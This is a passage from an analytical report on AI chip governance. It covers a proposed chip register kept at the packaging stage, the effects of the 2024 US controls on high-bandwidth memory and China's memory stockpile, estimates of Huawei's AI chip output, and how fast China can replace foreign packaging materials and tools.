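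A packager that can confirm what is in a chip could also report how many chips it has packaged. The idea of a chip register predates the foundry rule. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) argued that governments can oversee computing power more easily than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects that can be detected, counted and withheld, and few companies make them. They proposed a register to which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report transfers. Each chip could carry a unique identifier.

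The foundry rule already requires a limited count. Every quarter, foundries report how many controlled chips they sell to each authorised designer, with product names and model numbers. They do not have to report sales to approved designers, including Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, which used most of the world's CoWoS supply in 2025. BIS therefore gets figures for the companies it knows least about but not for most of the world's AI chips. That makes sense for catching shell companies, but a register would need to cover the approved designers.

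Packaging is a good place to start a register because that is where a complete AI chip first exists. A foundry's wafer count includes dies that will fail or go into other products. After packaging, the chips pass to server makers, resellers and data centres in many countries. TSMC packages most high-end AI chips at a few sites in Taiwan, so inspectors there could cover most production. A large secret packaging plant would also be hard to build, because it would need bonding and test machines from a few suppliers, who could report their sales.

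For each chip, the packager could record a serial number, the logic dies and HBM stacks inside, the result of the final test and the address to which it sent the finished product. Inspectors could compare these records with those of the foundry and the memory maker:

D = d × (P + F) + ΔS

Here D is the number of logic dies that arrived, d is the number in each package, P is the number of packages shipped, F is the number of packages that failed, and ΔS is the change in the plant's stock of dies, including those in unfinished or unsold packages. The same equation works for HBM stacks. To hide 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a plant would have to account for 20,000 missing logic dies and 80,000 missing HBM stacks.

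A plant could most easily explain missing chips by claiming that they had failed. Suppose it assembles a million packages and 2 percent of them fail, in line with the yields that TSMC reports for its large packages. If the plant secretly sold 10,000 good packages and recorded them as scrap, its failure rate would appear to rise from 2 to 3 percent. An inspector might attribute the rise to ordinary production problems. The register would therefore have to include failed packages, and someone would have to watch them being destroyed.

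Small counting errors matter because production is so large. DIGITIMES's forecast implies that TSMC will produce roughly 22 million high-end AI chips in 2027. If inspectors lost track of 0.1 percent of them, 22,000 would be missing, enough for a large AI cluster. Estimates based on wafer capacity are far too rough to detect a loss this small, so a useful register needs an entry for each chip.

### What a packager cannot see

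A packager knows its customer but may not know who owns that customer. The Sophgo case showed that a foundry can have the same problem. A packager also can't track chips after they leave its plant. If a server maker sells a registered chip to a reseller who smuggles it into China, the register will be wrong even though the packager's record is still correct. Keeping the register up to date would require reports from each later owner, occasional inspections of data centres, and a way to remove chips that have broken or worn out.

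A chip's performance is also partly hidden from the packager. The packager can count dies and memory, but the designer usually supplies the final test program. A designer could have the chip tested at a low speed and unlock more performance later with new software. Inspectors can use the size of the logic dies to set a rough upper limit on performance, which is one reason BIS uses transistor counts instead of asking the packager to measure performance.

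A new register would also miss the millions of AI chips already in use. Governments would need owners to declare them, and could check the declarations only against sales records. The problem would shrink as newer chips replaced the old ones.

These gaps are manageable for a domestic register. The United States could make reporting a condition of access to American chipmaking technology, as it did for foundries, but most of the records would come from Taiwan and depend on its cooperation. Chip designers would probably resist, because the data would reveal their sales volumes and product plans. An inspectorate would have to withhold each company's figures from its rivals and most officials.

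An international agreement would be much harder, because it would have to include Chinese production. Inspectors in Taiwan would not see the AI chips that Chinese companies package in China, and China would probably not allow inspections of its plants unless the United States and its partners accepted similar ones.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting AI training and verifying the limits by tracking chips and checking what they are used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. It notes that much of the technology does not yet exist or needs more testing. Monitoring devices can cover only chips that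 inspectors know about, so a count at packaging would help by giving inspectors a total to compare with the number of chips in declared data centres. A mismatch would show that chips were missing, but inspectors would need other evidence to find them.

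## What happened when high-bandwidth memory was controlled

In December 2024 the United States restricted exports to China of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside the logic in an AI chip. It also restricted some of the machines that build the stacks. This is the best real-world test of a back-end control so far, because the rule was meant to stop all HBM sales to Chinese companies, and analysts have since estimated how many AI chips China made without those sales. Chinese companies bought a huge stock before the deadline, which delayed the shortage. By 2026 Huawei was putting slower memory in about half of its AI chips.

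### Who makes the memory

Separate factories make high-bandwidth memory and logic dies, so a government can cut off a chip designer's memory supply and leave the designer with logic dies it cannot use.

SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States produce 97 percent of HBM wafers, according to AI Frontiers. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) gives their shares of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 as 50, 33 and 18 percent respectively (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding). Only two governments have jurisdiction over the companies' headquarters, and BIS claims authority over Korean stacks under the foreign direct product rule. Samsung's rush to ship before the deadline suggests that it expected to comply with the rule.

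HBM is far more expensive than the build-up film in a substrate. AI Frontiers puts HBM at half the production cost of an AI chip, so HBM suppliers had more to lose from a ban than Ajinomoto would from a ban on its film. But the AI boom soon gave the HBM suppliers other customers. By late 2026 buyers cared more about securing memory than about its price, according to a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted by 박 (2026), in *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*.

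### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect on December 2, 2024, but companies had until December 31 to comply with its controls on high-bandwidth memory. The rule covers memory stacks whose bandwidth density, or bandwidth divided by area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, as ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS’s December 5, 2024, Chip Controls* explains. Each stack in Nvidia's Blackwell delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second from 121 square millimetres, or 8.3 per square millimetre, about four times the limit.

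The control covers HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory. An HBM2E stack delivers at least 410 gigabytes per second from about 110 square millimetres, or about 3.7 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which is above the limit. This helps explain why Chinese companies hurried to buy HBM2E before the deadline. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), mistakenly describes the control as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E.

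Exporters need a licence to send high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes it will refuse if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of those places, and otherwise presumes it will approve, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign company's plant in China may therefore still be able to receive HBM. BIS's *§ 740.25 License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* also lets American and allied companies ship memory with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre without a licence, if they meet certain conditions.

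The controls on machines are patchier. This table follows Epoch AI's list of the steps in stacking dies.

| Step | Leading toolmakers | Does the US control cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Etching holes for vertical connections | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Lam's machines, but not Tokyo Electron's |
| Filling the holes with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco, Tokyo Seimitsu | Only in part |
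| Cutting wafers into dies | Disco and others | No |
| Hybrid bonding | Besi, Applied Materials, EV Group | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

Hybrid bonding joins the copper pads of two dies directly, without solder, which makes a stack thinner and allows more connections. Leaving it out of the rule probably made little difference to China's HBM output in 2026, because memory makers can still build the current generations with solder, but the omission matters more for later generations. Chinese buyers seem to be taking advantage of it. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one type of hybrid bonder, rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter, although Besi also sells other machines.

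The gap in etching may have mattered sooner. Patel and colleagues consider the vertical connections critical to making HBM, and Japanese companies can still sell China the equipment for them. The rule restricts the South Korean company Hanmi's machines for bonding newer memory with heat and pressure. Patel and colleagues do not think that restriction matters much, because a factory can run older bonding machines more slowly at little extra cost.

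BIS also added 140 organisations to the Entity List. It left out CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM, the ordinary memory that companies stack to make HBM. AI Frontiers attributes the omission to Japanese lobbying on behalf of Tokyo Electron, which gets 45 percent of its revenue from China. CXMT still faces limits on equipment for its most advanced memory, because the rule widened the definition of advanced DRAM to include chips with memory cells smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres (Holland & Knight, 2024).

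Later rules do not seem to have closed these gaps. The foundry rule of January 2025 amended and clarified the December rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The Bureau's summary of the November 2026 rule mentions no change for HBM or bonding machines. But HBM shares an entry on the control list with AI chips, so the new licence requirement may also apply to HBM shipped to the five countries that the rule added.

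### The stockpile

Chinese companies had plenty of warning before the control took effect. AI Frontiers reports that the US government signalled it for nine months before announcing it, and the rule then allowed almost another month of purchases. AI Frontiers counts 13 million stacks bought in that time, all from Samsung, 7 million of them in the final month. Patel and colleagues, in SemiAnalysis, count 11.4 million from Samsung and reach 13 million only by adding other suppliers. Because the totals match, AI Frontiers has probably attributed all suppliers' sales to Samsung. It may also have taken its figures from SemiAnalysis, in which case the match does not confirm the total.

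Huawei's top AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses eight stacks:

13,000,000 / 8 = 1,625,000 chips

This is the source of the common estimate that the stockpile could supply 1.6 million chips. That estimate assumes that every stack ends up in a working chip. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of packages work, which lowers the figure to 1.3 million. It also assumes that Huawei got 80 percent of the stacks, which leaves about 1 million chips for Huawei.

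By the same simple division, the stacks bought in the final month could supply 875,000 chips. Patel and colleagues estimate Huawei's total 2025 output at 805,000 AI chips, so a month's delay in the rule gave Chinese chipmakers about a year's supply of HBM. AI Frontiers concludes that future controls should come with almost no notice, even if allies have not yet agreed. But an ally might then refuse to enforce the control, which is a risk because most HBM comes from South Korea.

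Samsung also had stock to sell because it had failed to win enough orders from Western AI chipmakers. A buyer would struggle to find 7 million spare stacks in a month during the 2026 shortage. Money was less of an obstacle. AI Frontiers values the final month's purchases at over $1 billion, or roughly $150 per stack and $1,200 per chip. The cost per chip is about 30 times that of the film in a processor, but a company like Huawei could still afford it.

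Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's share of the stock came to about 166 million gigabytes, at 16 gigabytes per stack. By its estimate, Huawei had used about 122 million gigabytes by the end of 2025, allowing for failed packages, to make 300,000 of its older 910B chips and 610,000 910Cs. The remaining 45 million could supply 280,000 more working 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stock in 2026, two years after the control began. Some controlled memory also reached China after the deadline, at up to several times the normal price.

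### Huawei's chips in 2026

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. To get this figure, Epoch AI adds up the chips that each source of memory could support. It gives H100-equivalents only for the total, so the last column divides that total among the chips. Each Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, which leaves about 0.79 of an H100 for each 910C.

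| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | The stockpile, plus foreign HBM obtained in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Foreign HBM obtained in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

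Foreign HBM therefore still supports more than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of that computing power, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range.

The estimated total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips, but this is weaker support than it seems because half of the estimate comes from another press report, about Huawei's plans for the 950PR. The least certain figures are those for foreign HBM obtained after the deadline, which Epoch AI calls highly speculative.

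### What slower memory costs

The 950PR has the same logic dies as the 950DT but probably uses memory similar to the LPDDR found in phones. Epoch AI infers this partly from a picture that appears to show the chip with its memory too far from the logic to be HBM. At the start of 2026, CXMT could already make this kind of memory in volume but made very little HBM.

The 950PR's slower memory has a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, compared with 4 for the 950DT. If a model's weights take up 64 gigabytes, the 950PR can read them at most 25 times a second and the 950DT about 62 times. Generating text for a single user requires reading the weights once per token, so the 950PR would generate text at no more than 40 percent of the 950DT's speed.

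The loss is smaller in prompt processing, the task Huawei designed the 950PR for, because the chip can process many tokens each time it reads the weights. Huawei keeps its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating replies. Nvidia also sells a chip with similar speed and bandwidth, the RTX Pro 6000, so the design is not just a stopgap.

H100-equivalents don't reflect the effect of slower memory because they measure only arithmetic performance, so the 950PR and the 950DT get the same score. The chips in the table have a total memory bandwidth of about 3.9 million terabytes a second. If the 950PRs had the 950DT's memory, the total would be 5.7 million, so the slower memory reduces Huawei's total bandwidth by about a third.

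Without the slower memory, though, Huawei could not have made those 750,000 chips. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues considered such memory unsuitable for leading language models and predicted that Huawei would make fewer than a million chips in 2026 unless it got more foreign HBM. They were right about how little HBM China would make, and their forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips with Chinese HBM is close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000. But they underestimated how many chips Huawei could make with slower memory.

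### Forecasts to 2028

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. Its output would grow roughly eightfold in two years, from about 120,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 to just under 1 million in 2028, or about 1 percent of Nvidia's. The 880,000 figure for 2026 is not comparable because it includes chips that use foreign HBM or slower memory.

The forecast relies on SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 to 65 percent as other Chinese designers compete for it.

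In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte to grow to 9 times because Huawei's chips would be much weaker than Nvidia's. The total gap would then be about 100 times. Even if Huawei added foreign HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply, it would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output of computing power in 2028.

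The choice of measure matters here too. When Epoch AI compares memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. Nvidia has not settled how much memory its 2028 chip will have, and reports range from 192 gigabytes to one terabyte.

### How much HBM China can make

AI Frontiers predicted in February 2026 that Chinese companies would make about 7 million HBM "dies" that year, enough for about 600,000 AI chips. It assumed eight stacks per chip and a 70 percent yield:

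7,000,000 × 0.7 / 8 = 612,500

The calculation is correct only if the 7 million units are finished stacks. A stack contains at least about eight dies, so 7 million dies would make at most 875,000 stacks, enough for about 77,000 chips.

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips is 40 percent of AI Frontiers' forecast, but the gap in memory is wider. Epoch AI's chips have only four stacks each, or 960,000 in all. If a fifth of packages fail and other designers get their share of CXMT's output, China would need to make about 1.5 million stacks. That is less than a quarter of the 7 million for AI Frontiers' forecast, and fairly close to the 2 million that Patel and colleagues expected from CXMT.

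Timing could explain most of the gap. Epoch AI treats CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month as the rate at the end of 2026, not the average for the year, and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished chip. If the rate rose steadily from 5,000 at the end of 2025, only about 100,000 wafers would be started early enough to be in chips finished in 2026, compared with 360,000 in a full year at 30,000 a month. Epoch AI says these two assumptions cut its estimate by three quarters. Without them, it would be about 6 million stacks, close to AI Frontiers' 7 million. AI Frontiers calls its number a best guess, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

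News about CXMT supports the lower estimates. In August 2026, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that the company had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type that earned the leading suppliers most of their HBM revenue in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. In late October, Reuters reported that CXMT expected to begin limited production within two months, with yields (the share of chips that work) of only 20 to 30 percent, compared with about 70 percent at SK hynix.

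Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 may even be too high. The 950DT needs about 1,000 gigabytes per second from each of its four stacks. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's previous generation, HBM3, which typically delivers about 820 gigabytes per second. Memory that CXMT makes in November or December will also arrive too late for most chips finished in 2026.

CXMT's financial results look much stronger, but they are weak evidence of progress in HBM. Its revenue in the third quarter rose more than sevenfold from a year earlier to 118.7 billion yuan, and its share of world DRAM revenue was 9 percent, according to Chen (2026), in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*. That share was 5 percent a year earlier and 10 percent in the second quarter. 박 reports that Counterpoint attributes the boom mainly to prices, because DRAM shipments grew by only about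 4 percent. CXMT's gross margin was almost 90 percent. The profits can pay for new HBM lines, but they also make it costly to move wafers from ordinary memory to HBM, most of which fails.

### What the control caused

The ban on sales and the weakness of Chinese memory makers together caused the shortage. CXMT's poor yields would hardly matter to Huawei if it could buy freely from Samsung, and Huawei would need Samsung less if CXMT could make good HBM in volume. Dividing the blame in percentages would therefore make little sense, but it is possible to ask how much more Huawei could have made without the ban.

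Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's 2026 output would have grown from 300,000 chips to more than 5 million 910Cs if it had enough HBM for all the logic dies that Chinese factories could make. This estimate is probably too high. Five million 910Cs need 640 million gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will use about 1.7 billion gigabytes in 2026, or 52 percent of world supply. Huawei would therefore have needed about a fifth of the world's HBM in a year when everyone was short of it.

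Even 5 million 910Cs would provide about 4 million H100-equivalents, or 17 percent of Nvidia's output. The ban on high-bandwidth memory can therefore explain at most the difference between 880,000 and 4 million H100-equivalents. The rest of the gap with Nvidia comes from Huawei's weaker chips and its limited supply of logic dies, which have more to do with lithography than with memory.

The ban's effect in 2025 was smaller and is harder to establish. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have made 1,175,000 chips that year instead of 805,000 with more HBM. But according to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei still had about 2.8 million HBM stacks at the end of the year. Either it was saving them for 2026, or something else also held back production.

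The December 2024 controls on machines probably did little to limit CXMT's HBM output in 2026. AI Frontiers cites an analysis that found CXMT had stockpiled enough equipment to last through 2026 or 2027. The company began developing HBM3E as early as 2024, so inexperience could explain much of its low yield. Older restrictions on advanced chipmaking equipment, including lithography machines, also make it harder for CXMT to catch up. The 2024 controls should matter more once the company needs to expand beyond its stockpile.

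China's requests in trade talks are better evidence of the ban's effect than chip prices are. Patel and colleagues report that Beijing asked Washington to relax the HBM controls, but did not ask for more access to TSMC or to lithography machines. This suggests that HBM was the more urgent problem, although Beijing might have asked for what it expected to get. Reuters reported that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Those increases are unreliable evidence because memory became more expensive everywhere in 2026, and even Nvidia is considering using less of it in a future chip.

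A shortage of HBM at Huawei also does not mean an equal shortage of computing power in China. AI Frontiers notes that the Trump administration decided to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which has much more memory bandwidth than Chinese chips. The H200 comes with HBM, so Chinese AI companies that can buy it do not have to wait for CXMT to make HBM.

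## Estimating how fast China can replace foreign back-end inputs

When Chinese companies lost access to foreign HBM, they responded in two ways, which the CSIS column *Designing Out U.S. Technology* calls designing out and designing around. Designing out means finding another source for a foreign input, as Huawei did by turning to Chinese HBM. Designing around means developing a product that doesn't need the input, as Huawei did by putting slower memory in the Ascend 950PR.

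*The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, by Whitney, Schleich and Reinsch, distinguishes designing out from designing around and argues that American controls have sped up both. Two American toolmakers that could lose sales to controls, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the report. Its warnings about the cost to American companies therefore deserve some caution, but the distinction is still useful. Designing out takes as long as the new supplier needs to catch up. Designing around can be quicker, but the product usually performs worse and may need more of some other foreign input.

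### From a sample to a steady supply

A new supplier first has to make a working sample. A customer then qualifies it by building it into finished packages and testing them. After that, the supplier has to raise its yield to an acceptable level and add enough capacity to meet the customer's need. The substitution time is

T = W + Q + Y + V − O

W is the time to make a working sample, Q the time for qualification, Y the time to reach an acceptable yield, V the time to build up volume, and O the time saved by doing some of these steps in parallel.

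Suppose a Chinese company already has a sample of a new insulating film, so W is zero. If qualification takes 18 months, improving yield takes 12 and building a new plant takes 24, the total is 54 months. Starting the plant at the same time as qualification would cut the total to 36 months. The company would then risk building a plant for a film that customers reject, but state funding can make that risk easier to accept.

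The time needed to replace foreign inputs varies widely. Samsung was using South Korean hydrogen fluoride in part of its production 14 months after Japan's 2019 controls began. CXMT began developing its HBM3E in 2024 or earlier, and still expected most of its output to fail in late 2026.

Companies announce progress at every stage, but many announcements say little about supply.

| Stage | Convincing public sign | Weak sign |
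|---|---|---|
| Working sample | Test results from a customer or an independent laboratory | A display at a trade fair |
| Qualification | A named customer approves a specific product | The supplier says it has sent out samples |
| Acceptable yield | Repeat orders, or a yield figure from regular production | A yield figure from a pilot line |
| Volume | Sales by product in company accounts, teardowns of chips on sale, falling imports | A groundbreaking ceremony or a planned capacity figure |

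JCET, the largest Chinese packaging company, illustrates the delay between announcing a plant and starting production. In June 2026 it said it would spend 7.8 billion yuan ($1.15 billion) on an advanced packaging plant in Shanghai. JCET expects to complete the first phase, which covers construction and equipment, in the second half of 2028 (Shen, 2026, *China’s JCET to build new plant in Shanghai*). Customers would still have to qualify the new lines, so the plant may add little output before 2029.

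### What Chinese packagers already produce

Huawei's output is the best evidence that Chinese companies can package AI chips in volume. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 610,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of 2025, each with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks. Foreign packagers could not legally serve Huawei without an American licence, so Chinese companies almost certainly assembled these chips.

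SJ Semiconductor probably does much of China's work of this kind. SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, and JCET founded it in 2014, and SMIC sold its stake in 2021. Packages that combine several dies grew from 5.3 percent of SJ's revenue in 2022 to more than 56 percent by mid-2025, according to The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China's race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026). Customers don't pay for samples on that scale, so the figure is good evidence of volume production. It doesn't show how many packages contained HBM or what share worked. SJ's shares began trading in Shanghai on April 21, 2026, according to its listing announcement, so its published accounts now provide a regular check.

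SJ's capacity plans are weaker evidence. The Chinese broker Kaiyuan Securities (2025) cited a local government announcement that two SJ projects would eventually process 16,000 wafers a month for multi-die packages. At 16 packages per wafer and an 80 percent yield, that would be about 2.5 million packages a year, well above the 1.5 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. But this is the capacity once the projects are finished and running fully, and some of the wafers would go to other products. Li (2026) reported in *China advanced packaging maker SJ Semiconductor starts US$1.5bn 3DIC project* that SJ has also started building a 10 billion yuan plant in Shanghai for stacked chips, but the plant adds nothing to supply yet.

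JCET is further along at its home base in Jiangyin, where it opened an advanced packaging facility in June 2026, according to *JCET opens 3D packaging plant to target AI power modules, CPO demand* (Li, 2026). This is better evidence than a plan, but the plant's products include power modules, which are much easier to assemble than a processor with HBM.

Tongfu has the best evidence of qualification. *Inside China's Advanced Packaging Rush*, by leonliao, cites Chinese reports that Tongfu's plant in Penang, Malaysia, passed validation for a package containing several 3-nanometre dies. This suggests Tongfu can meet a demanding customer's standards, which is plausible given its long work for AMD. But the reports don't mention HBM, and the plant is outside China. Huatian, another large packager, is spending about 10 billion yuan on a site where it hopes to speed up mass production of packages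 with logic and memory side by side. That goal suggests it is not making many yet.

In September 2026, Li reported in *20 of China's OSATs push into advanced packaging amid EUV curbs* that China's advanced packaging effort had spread to specialist packagers and startups. The number of companies is a poor measure of capacity. "Advanced packaging" also includes products such as small radio chips, so an analyst should count a newcomer only when it has a paying customer for packages that join logic to HBM.

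### The cost of a failed package

If a packager attaches n parts and each attachment succeeds with probability p, the share of good packages is

G = pⁿ

For ten parts, G is about 90 percent if p is 99 percent, and about 74 percent if p is 97 percent. The formula assumes that failures are independent, but one warped substrate can break many connections at once, so the formula is better for comparing packagers than for predicting an exact yield.

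Suppose two packagers each receive 8 million HBM stacks, enough for a million packages with two logic dies and eight stacks each. The better packager produces about 904,000 working packages and the weaker one about 737,000. The weaker packager's failures use up 2.1 million stacks, more than the roughly 1.5 million that Epoch AI's estimates imply China will make in 2026.

When a package fails, the company can't remove its memory stacks undamaged. A company that can buy more memory loses only money, but one with a fixed supply also loses the chip it could have made with those stacks. A packager can reduce the loss by attaching and testing the logic first, so that it doesn't add memory to a package that has already failed.

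Epoch AI assumes an 80 percent yield for Huawei, which implies a success rate of about 97.8 percent per part for a ten-part package. Raising the per-part rate to 99 percent would give Huawei 13 percent more chips from the same amount of HBM.

### Substrates, film and glass cloth

Chinese packagers also need substrates, and the evidence for domestic supply of these is much weaker. Factories in mainland China make substrates with Ajinomoto's film, but foreign companies own some of those factories, and AI chips need much larger substrates than ordinary processors do. leonliao lists advanced substrates among the gaps in China's packaging industry. Finding a Chinese-made substrate in a teardown of a large AI processor would be convincing evidence of progress.

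Glass substrates get more attention. China has long processed large sheets of glass for screens, and *China's glass substrate supply chain takes shape for AI chip packaging* (Li, 2026) describes companies organising around the technology. WG Tech, one of the most advanced of these companies, has made only samples or small batches, according to leonliao.

Chinese companies make less than 5 percent of the build-up film that China uses. Even if their output doubled every year, they would need more than four years to reach the 20-fold increase that would cover China's present use. But the film could go to AI chips first. At Palliser's estimate of less than $40 of film per processor, making 1.5 million chips a year would take less than $60 million of film. A single modest plant might make that much, so getting the film qualified is likely to take longer than adding capacity. No AI chip designer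 is known to have approved a Chinese film.

For low-expansion glass cloth, capacity is a larger part of the problem. According to *What Does Nittobo Do?* (Sean, 2026), Chinese manufacturers' yields are still low, and new glass-yarn furnaces are the bottleneck in expansion even at Nittobo. Nittobo already has the recipe and the customers, yet it expects to take until fiscal 2029 to reach 3.6 times its fiscal 2025 capacity (Li, 2026, *Nittobo's T-Glass supply crunch deepens despite 3.6-fold capacity expansion plan*). That is growth of about 38 percent a year. A Chinese competitor would have to build furnaces while still learning to make the glass.

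Securities Times' *电子布产业掀扩产潮！“行业一哥”计划再投超24亿元* reports a wave of expansion among Chinese makers of electronic glass cloth. Much of that industry makes cloth for ordinary circuit boards, so new plants aren't evidence that China can replace T-glass. DIGITIMES counts new capacity as effective only after yields have risen and customers have approved the cloth. The companies it names as an emerging second source are Taiwanese, and even they won't relieve the shortage soon, since Wang (2026), in *High-end fiberglass cloth supply tightens; shortages to persist through 2027*, expects it to last through 2027.

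### Packaging and test tools

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that Chinese toolmakers lost global market share in 2025 in every major category of assembly, test and packaging tools. They kept gaining share in tools for making circuits on wafers, although lithography remained one of their weakest areas.

Between 2019 and 2024, by contrast, Chinese companies gained four percentage points of market share in advanced packaging tools, to reach 7 percent, and five points in test tools, according to CSET's earlier analysis. CSET's "advanced packaging tools" category covers wafer-processing machines adapted for packaging, such as those that etch holes or deposit metal, but not bonders. Chinese companies lost share in bonders and other conventional assembly tools even before 2025.

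The averages also hide large differences between types of test tools. Chinese companies had 69 percent of the 2024 market for machines that test simple components, but only 5 percent of the market for machines that test complex processors. AI chips need the second type, which comes mostly from Advantest and Teradyne.

Chinese toolmakers can lose market share while selling more. Worldwide sales of test equipment rose by 55 percent in 2025 and those of assembly and packaging equipment by 21 percent, according to SEMI, which attributes the growth in testing to AI chips and HBM. If Chinese sales of processor testers had grown by 40 percent in a market that grew by 55 percent, their share would have fallen from 5 to about 4.5 percent. CSET's data also cover worldwide sales without identifying where each tool went, so they don't show how much Chinese packagers bought from Chinese toolmakers.

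Yole Group found that in 2025 Chinese companies supplied more than 30 percent of the tools sold in China for etching, deposition, polishing and thinning, but only around 12 percent of those for measurement and inspection. These figures include tools for wafer factories, so they probably overstate how far packagers have switched to Chinese tools.

Asia Times calls China's back end "relatively immune to US technology blocks" because the country has a large, technologically sophisticated packaging industry. This is largely true of packaging services, since a ban on foreign packagers would do little to Huawei, but much less true of the tools those services use. Three Japanese makers of wafer-processing tools sold nearly 20 percent less to China in the last fiscal year, according to Nikkei figures relayed by TrendForce. Over the same period, sales to China grew by roughly 20 percent at Advantest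 and almost 10 percent at Disco, both of which make back-end tools.

China's packagers were therefore expanding with foreign machines that governments still let them buy, so their apparent immunity depends partly on governments continuing to allow those sales. CSET's figures are consistent with this, because a packager that can still buy a proven Japanese tester has little reason to risk expensive chips on a new Chinese one. A ban would change that, so substitution under a ban could be faster than recent market shares suggest.

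Chinese hybrid bonders are still at the first or second stage. Naura, China's largest toolmaker, unveiled one in March 2026, according to Epoch AI. AsiaAI.FYI's *China's Advanced Packaging Push* (2026) relays a South Korean report that much of the new Chinese packaging equipment, including tools from Naura and AMEC, is in early validation. Orders at Naura's foreign rival Besi, which has been selling more to China, reached a record €250 million in the last quarter of 2025. Repeat orders from a large Chinese memory maker or packager would be much stronger evidence of Naura's progress than another product launch.

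### Larger packages instead of finer circuits

CSIS argues that companies can use advanced packaging to design around controls on advanced chips, joining several weaker dies to match or exceed the best chips without access to the most advanced manufacturing. This has not happened so far for AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 joins two logic dies but has only about half the computing power of an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

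Huawei aims to quadruple performance between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, which is due in late 2028. Epoch AI expects the 970's manufacturing process to fit only about 20 percent more transistors into the same area. If nothing else improved, Huawei would need about 3.3 times as much logic silicon (4 / 1.2). That would raise the total from about 800 square millimetres to 2,670, or from two dies of the present size to about seven. Better circuit design could reduce the number of dies.

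Each extra part in a package lowers the package yield. The 950DT has two logic dies and four memory stacks. If each part had a 97.8 percent chance of success, about 87 percent of these six-part packages would work. With seven logic dies and eight stacks, the share would fall to about 72 percent. Using larger dies would reduce the number of parts, but a higher share of the dies would be defective.

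Using larger packages to work around the lack of EUV lithography would also make Huawei more dependent on build-up film and low-expansion glass cloth, which Japan could restrict.

### Stacking logic on logic

Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which splits a circuit between two logic dies bonded one on top of the other. Some signals then take a short vertical path instead of a long one across a die. Huawei is using the method first in phone processors. For the 2026 model, it reports 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre, 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed. Its first AI chip with stacked logic, the Ascend 990, is due in 2030.

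Phone chips are much easier to stack because they are small. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone die with a 70 percent yield. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the stacks (0.7²) would work before any bonding failures. At the same defect density, about 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would be good, and only 1 or 2 percent of stacks would work. At 400 square millimetres, the die size in the Ascend 950, about 35 percent of dies would be good and 12 percent of stacks would work.

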